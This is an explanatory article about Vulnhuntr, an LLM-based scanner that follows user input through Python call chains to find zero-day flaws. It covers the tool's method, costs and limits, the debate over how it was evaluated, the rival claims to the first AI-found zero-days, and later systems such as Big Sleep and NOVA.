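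The model file programme continued after the change, but its future became less certain. In an earlier version of its FAQ, huntr promised to give ample notice before any change and to process every pending report first. The later version drops both promises and says only that the programme will stay while huntr sees how the launch goes.

McInerney doesn't appear to have commented publicly on any of this. Huntr's announcement is signed by "The Huntr Team" and names no one, and nothing shows that he took part in the decision.

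## How does Vulnhuntr work, and was it the first AI to find zero-days?

McInerney and Salvati announced Vulnhuntr in October 2024 at No Hat, a security conference in Italy, and released it for free. In their talk abstract, in No Hat's *LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2024), they acknowledged that earlier attempts to find flaws with language models had "extremely mixed" results and promised to also cover their own failures.

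Most static analysis tools compare code with prewritten patterns or rules. A rule can match a command that is dangerous in principle, but the tools often can't determine whether an outsider's input ever reaches it, so they raise many false alarms. *RealVuln* (2026), a comparison of such tools, cites a report by Ghost Security that classified 91% of 2,166 findings as noise. For one type of flaw in Python web applications, the share was 99.5%.

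A language model can judge code more flexibly, but pasting in a whole project worked badly in 2024. Many projects were too big for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. McInerney explained in Help Net Security's *Vulnhuntr* that irrelevant code also made a model more likely to miss real flaws or report false ones. He and Salvati therefore gave the model only the call chain, the sequence of functions that a piece of user input passes through.

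### Following the input

Vulnhuntr first searches a project for files that handle input from remote users, such as those that answer web requests. The model then reads each file and lists the types of flaw it might contain. This list is only a starting point, because the model hasn't yet read the rest of the project.

Vulnhuntr then analyzes each suspected vulnerability type with a prompt written for that type. The file usually calls functions that are defined elsewhere, and the model replies with the names of those it needs for the analysis. Ordinary software finds their code and adds it to the model's input. This repeats until the model has the whole call chain, from the user's input to the server's output. The model then gives a final analysis with its reasoning, a proof of concept and a confidence score.

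A flaw in Ragflow, an open source AI tool, shows why the extra code matters. One of Ragflow's functions lets a user add a language model. The user sends a provider's name, which the function uses to look up a class, a template for building objects. The function then creates an object from that class.

According to MITRE's *Remote Code Execution in infiniflow/ragflow* (2024), the function did not check the name properly, so an attacker could potentially run their own code on the server. The line that creates the object can look harmless unless the reader knows that the name comes from a user and what the program does with it.

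The flaw became CVE-2024-10131, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. An attacker needed at least a basic account to exploit it, which the MLflow flaw of 2023 did not require. Dark Reading's *Open Source LLM Tool Sniffs Out Python Zero-Days* (2024) reported on 24 October that Ragflow had already fixed it. But users can't tell from the MITRE entry which version contains the fix.

McInerney wrote in a guide for huntr that a score of 8 or more means the flaw is probably real, 7 means it is worth investigating, and anything below 6 is unlikely to be a flaw. These are rules of thumb. The guide doesn't cover a score of 6, and it gives no figures for how often findings with each score turned out to be real.

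The guide's example is a file-download flaw in an older version of gpt_academic, a popular AI tool. The model gave the flaw, a local file include, a score of 9. According to its output, gpt_academic rewrote a file's address before checking it, and the check left two folders unrestricted. McInerney then sent gpt_academic a request to confirm that the attack worked.

He told every user to do the same and warned them in capital letters not to paste the program's output into a report. He also recommended running the program several times. The model's answers vary, so a single run that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe.

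### Results, limits and costs

McInerney said Vulnhuntr had found more than a dozen zero-days by the time it launched. Cyber Security News' *New AI Tool to Discover 0-Days at Large Scale* reported that this took only a few hours of running time. The affected projects included the AI tools gpt_academic, ComfyUI, FastChat and Ragflow. McInerney and Salvati already knew this kind of software well from their work at huntr.

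The program looked for seven types of flaw, all of which an attacker can exploit remotely:

- Local file include is the type of flaw that McInerney had reported in MLflow.
- Arbitrary file overwrite lets an outsider replace files on the server.
- Remote code execution lets them run their own code on it.
- Cross-site scripting lets them plant code in a web page that other people open.
- SQL injection lets them slip commands into a request to the database.
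- Server-side request forgery makes the server send requests for them, often to internal systems they can't reach directly.
- An insecure direct object reference lets them open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request.

Vulnhuntr handled only Python, and the guide advised users to choose projects written almost entirely in it. In a project that was 60% Python and 40% JavaScript, Vulnhuntr might fail to follow the input where it passed from one language to the other. It also wasn't designed to find flaws that only someone already using the computer could exploit.

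The technology news site The Register reported that it typically cost under $0.50 to analyse one or two files, and $1 to $3 to analyse all of a project's network-related files. At those prices an amateur could scan dozens of projects. A user could save money by finding the files that handle input and starting the program there, which also gave better results, according to the guide.

Larger jobs could still become very expensive. PyPI's *AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection using Large Language Models* describes a later version by another developer, who added a spending limit and warned of "hefty bills". The page also lists flaws in Langflow, LLaVA, gpt-researcher and Letta as a sample.

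The easy finds may not have lasted long. In the guide, McInerney wrote that other people had probably already scanned many of the best targets on huntr. He suggested scanning new projects as soon as huntr added them, or looking elsewhere. He thought the program was useful even when it didn't find a complete flaw, because it could point a human researcher to suspicious code.

### Design lessons

In *Hacking the Edges of Knowledge*, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2024) called the presentation his favourite from No Hat so far and drew six lessons from it. The most general lesson was to give a model narrow tasks and require answers in a fixed format, because it becomes unreliable on broad tasks. Prompts also worked better with clear instructions and tags separating their parts. Aitel added from his own experience that careful wording matters less as models get larger.

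He agreed with McInerney and Salvati that selecting the code is worthwhile even for a model with a huge context window. According to Cyber Security News, Protect AI also thought that supplying just the call chain would still reduce errors, though it expected larger windows to make the selection less necessary.

Finding the right code is difficult in Python because a variable can hold different kinds of object at different times, so the text alone may not show which of several functions with the same name the program will call. McInerney and Salvati used Jedi, a library that autocompletes code in editors. They recommended rewriting this part with another library, tree-sitter, to cover C and C++. Aitel would have used an editor plugin for Python, which could also have given the model a debugger to watch code as it runs.

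McInerney and Salvati had doubts about two popular ways of improving a model. Fine-tuning, which here means training the model further on examples of vulnerable code, could make it oversensitive, so that it reported flaws everywhere. Retrieval-augmented generation uses a search system to find relevant passages and add them to the model's input, but the search may return code on the same subject and miss the exact function that the program calls next.

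Aitel found these doubts valuable because they contradicted the common view of how to build such a system. He noted that the models were remarkably good at finding ways around a program's defences, and that nobody yet understood the limits of this ability. The lessons come from two developers' experience with one program, and Aitel reported no controlled tests of these lessons.

### The dispute with Daniel Kang

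McInerney criticised earlier academic papers on language models and zero-days for using simulated settings and not finding unknown flaws in real software. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who had co-written papers of this kind, replied in The Register that simulated settings are accepted practice. He also objected that Protect AI had given no false-positive rate for Vulnhuntr and no comparison with other tools.

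Both men had a point. In a simulated test, researchers know where the flaws are, so they can count how many a model finds and misses. They also avoid attacking anyone's live system. But success on prepared examples doesn't prove that a model can find new flaws in software people use. Vulnhuntr's findings did prove this, at least where maintainers or human testers confirmed the flaws.

Kang's objection matters more for anyone deciding whether to use the program. A dozen real flaws would be an excellent result from 20 reports and a poor one from 2,000, because someone has to check each report. Protect AI said that tracing the call chain reduced false alarms, which is plausible, but it published no measurement. The launch figures also don't show whether a cheaper conventional scanner would have found the same flaws.

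*RealVuln*, an example of a proper comparison, tests 15 scanners on 26 Python projects with 796 labelled findings, and adds 120 traps to measure false alarms. Three of the scanners use fixed rules, ten are set-ups of general-purpose language models, and two are specialised security systems. But the projects are deliberately vulnerable teaching and competition programs, so the benchmark has some of the artificiality McInerney complained about.

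### Was Vulnhuntr first?

McInerney told Help Net Security that Vulnhuntr was "basically one of the first LLM agents" and that its launch included zero-day disclosures "well before tools like Google's Big Sleep". The later version on PyPI goes further with the slogan "World's first autonomous AI-discovered 0day vulnerabilities". Whether any such claim holds depends on whether we go by the date a flaw was found, reported privately to the maintainers, or announced publicly.

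| System | Example | Date of find | Public announcement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Medium | OpenBSD kernel flaw | Early 2024 | 17 August 2024 | Openwall |
| ZeroPath | Fonoster flaw | 21 July 2024, as listed | By 29 October 2024 | Karger |
| Atlantis | SQLite flaw | By 6 August 2024 | By 17 August 2024 | Team Atlanta, Openwall |
| Big Sleep | SQLite flaw | By early October 2024 | About the end of October 2024 | Google Project Zero |
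| Vulnhuntr | Ragflow flaw | By 18 October 2024 | October 2024 | MITRE, No Hat |

Big Sleep is an AI agent from Google. Google Project Zero (2024) gave it recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database, and asked it to look for related flaws that remained. The agent read the code, wrote a test and ran it in a debugger until the program crashed. Google reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

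Vulnhuntr launched publicly at most a few weeks before Google's announcement, so "well before" is an exaggeration. Google had made its private report before the launch. McInerney and Salvati must have reported some of their flaws privately before they spoke at No Hat, but without the dates we can't say which team contacted a maintainer first. The Ragflow entry doesn't settle this, because someone can reserve a CVE number long after the discovery.

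Google claimed only that Big Sleep was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software, which is narrower than many headlines suggested. Memory-safety flaws let a program read or write parts of memory that it shouldn't, and Vulnhuntr didn't look for them. ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* noted that Google acknowledged other AI tools had already found other types of flaws. The claims about Big Sleep and Vulnhuntr can therefore both be true.

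The two achievements are also hard to rank. Vulnhuntr found many more flaws, but in young AI tools that few people had tested. SQLite had been through years of fuzzing, which means feeding a program vast numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Google couldn't find Big Sleep's SQLite flaw by fuzzing, even after 150 hours of processor time. Big Sleep also triggered the crash itself, whereas Vulnhuntr left a person to confirm its findings.

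ZeroPath is a stronger rival for the earliest discovery. Karger (2024), in *Autonomous Discovery of Critical Zero-Days*, listed 19 flaws that the company's tool had found, the first on 21 July 2024. Eight of them were in Ragflow and dated from 2 September. Like Vulnhuntr, the tool maps how a program's functions call each other, but it adds further AI agents to test whether a suspected attack is plausible.

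More than half of the flaws ZeroPath found concerned permissions, such as one that let a user delete another's conversations. Karger admitted that most were simple enough for a human reviewer to find. His summary appeared on 29 October, after Vulnhuntr's launch, and the dates in it are the company's own. He doesn't say whether they are when ZeroPath discovered the flaws or when it reported them to the maintainers, but either would put its first finds about three months before No Hat.

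Team Atlanta has better evidence of an early find. Its system, Atlantis, used language models and conventional analysis to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite during the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* reproduces the developers' fix, dated 6 August 2024. The flaw was minor and could only crash the program, but the slogan on PyPI isn't limited to serious flaws.

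Alfredo Ortega may have used AI to find a zero-day even earlier. In a message that Openwall (2024) published on 17 August, he reported that he had used the language model Mistral-Medium almost six months earlier to find a flaw in the kernel, or core, of the OpenBSD operating system. That date comes from his own account, but he made the find public two months before Vulnhuntr's launch.

AI had contributed to vulnerability research in a more limited way since 2023. Google was using language models to write the small test programs that fuzzing needs. Google's *Leveling up fuzzing* (2024) credits this work with finding 26 flaws, including one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The models helped the fuzzer reach more code, but the fuzzer exposed the flaws, so most people wouldn't say an AI found them by itself.

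Vulnhuntr was therefore one of the first AI systems to find zero-days, but not the first. It may have been the first free program that let anyone scan Python web applications in this way and had found several real zero-days. An exhaustive search of earlier projects might still disprove this narrower claim.

### Later systems

AI systems rapidly improved at finding vulnerabilities after 2024. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge detected 86% of the planted flaws in 2025, compared with 37% a year earlier. In May 2025 the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a remotely exploitable zero-day in the Linux kernel. The model produced about 50 useless results for each useful one. By late 2025, Google had listed more than 70 vulnerabilities found by Big Sleep.

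In 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, tested AI on a far larger scale. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* describes the group's NOVA system, which combines several leading AI models. In two months, NOVA analysed 3,915 open source projects and found 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities, 99.4% of them previously unreported. About 40% were rated high or critical severity under the newest scoring standard, or 29% under the previous one.

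NOVA starts from much the same idea as Vulnhuntr. It finds where outside input enters a program, identifies dangerous operations and checks whether a path connects them. The main difference is that NOVA then builds a working attack and repeats it in a clean, isolated copy of the software, which should expose a mistaken theory before anyone reports it. No human is needed until the final review.

Unit 42 also compared individual models on 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 confirmed vulnerabilities, 185 of which no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that the others missed. This suggests a Vulnhuntr user relying on a single model would have missed many flaws, however well the program selected the code.

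The total of 14,090 may overstate the number of separate mistakes to fix. Unit 42 counts 4,141 cases in which an application could reach a flaw in an outside package it uses, and these came from vulnerabilities in only 1,280 packages. If the total includes those cases, there were considerably fewer separate mistakes. Unit 42 also doesn't report how many of the findings maintainers have accepted, and its parent company sells protection against unpatched flaws. Python had little weight in the test because it shared a group of only 12 projects with several other languages.

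Access to the newest model may matter less than these figures suggest. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a workflow built around models that anyone could use, including Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. The workflow reproduced well-known finds by more advanced models, such as a 1998 flaw in OpenBSD, and discovered new zero-days. Reproducing a published find is easier than making it, because the developer knows there is something to look for, but that advantage doesn't apply to the new zero-days.

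This and Unit 42's experience both support McInerney and Salvati's belief that the software around a model matters. Unit 42 found that a single model just told to look for vulnerabilities produces too much noise and still misses whole types of flaw. But its account of NOVA doesn't name McInerney or mention Vulnhuntr, and the fact that he works for the same company isn't enough to credit him with the system.
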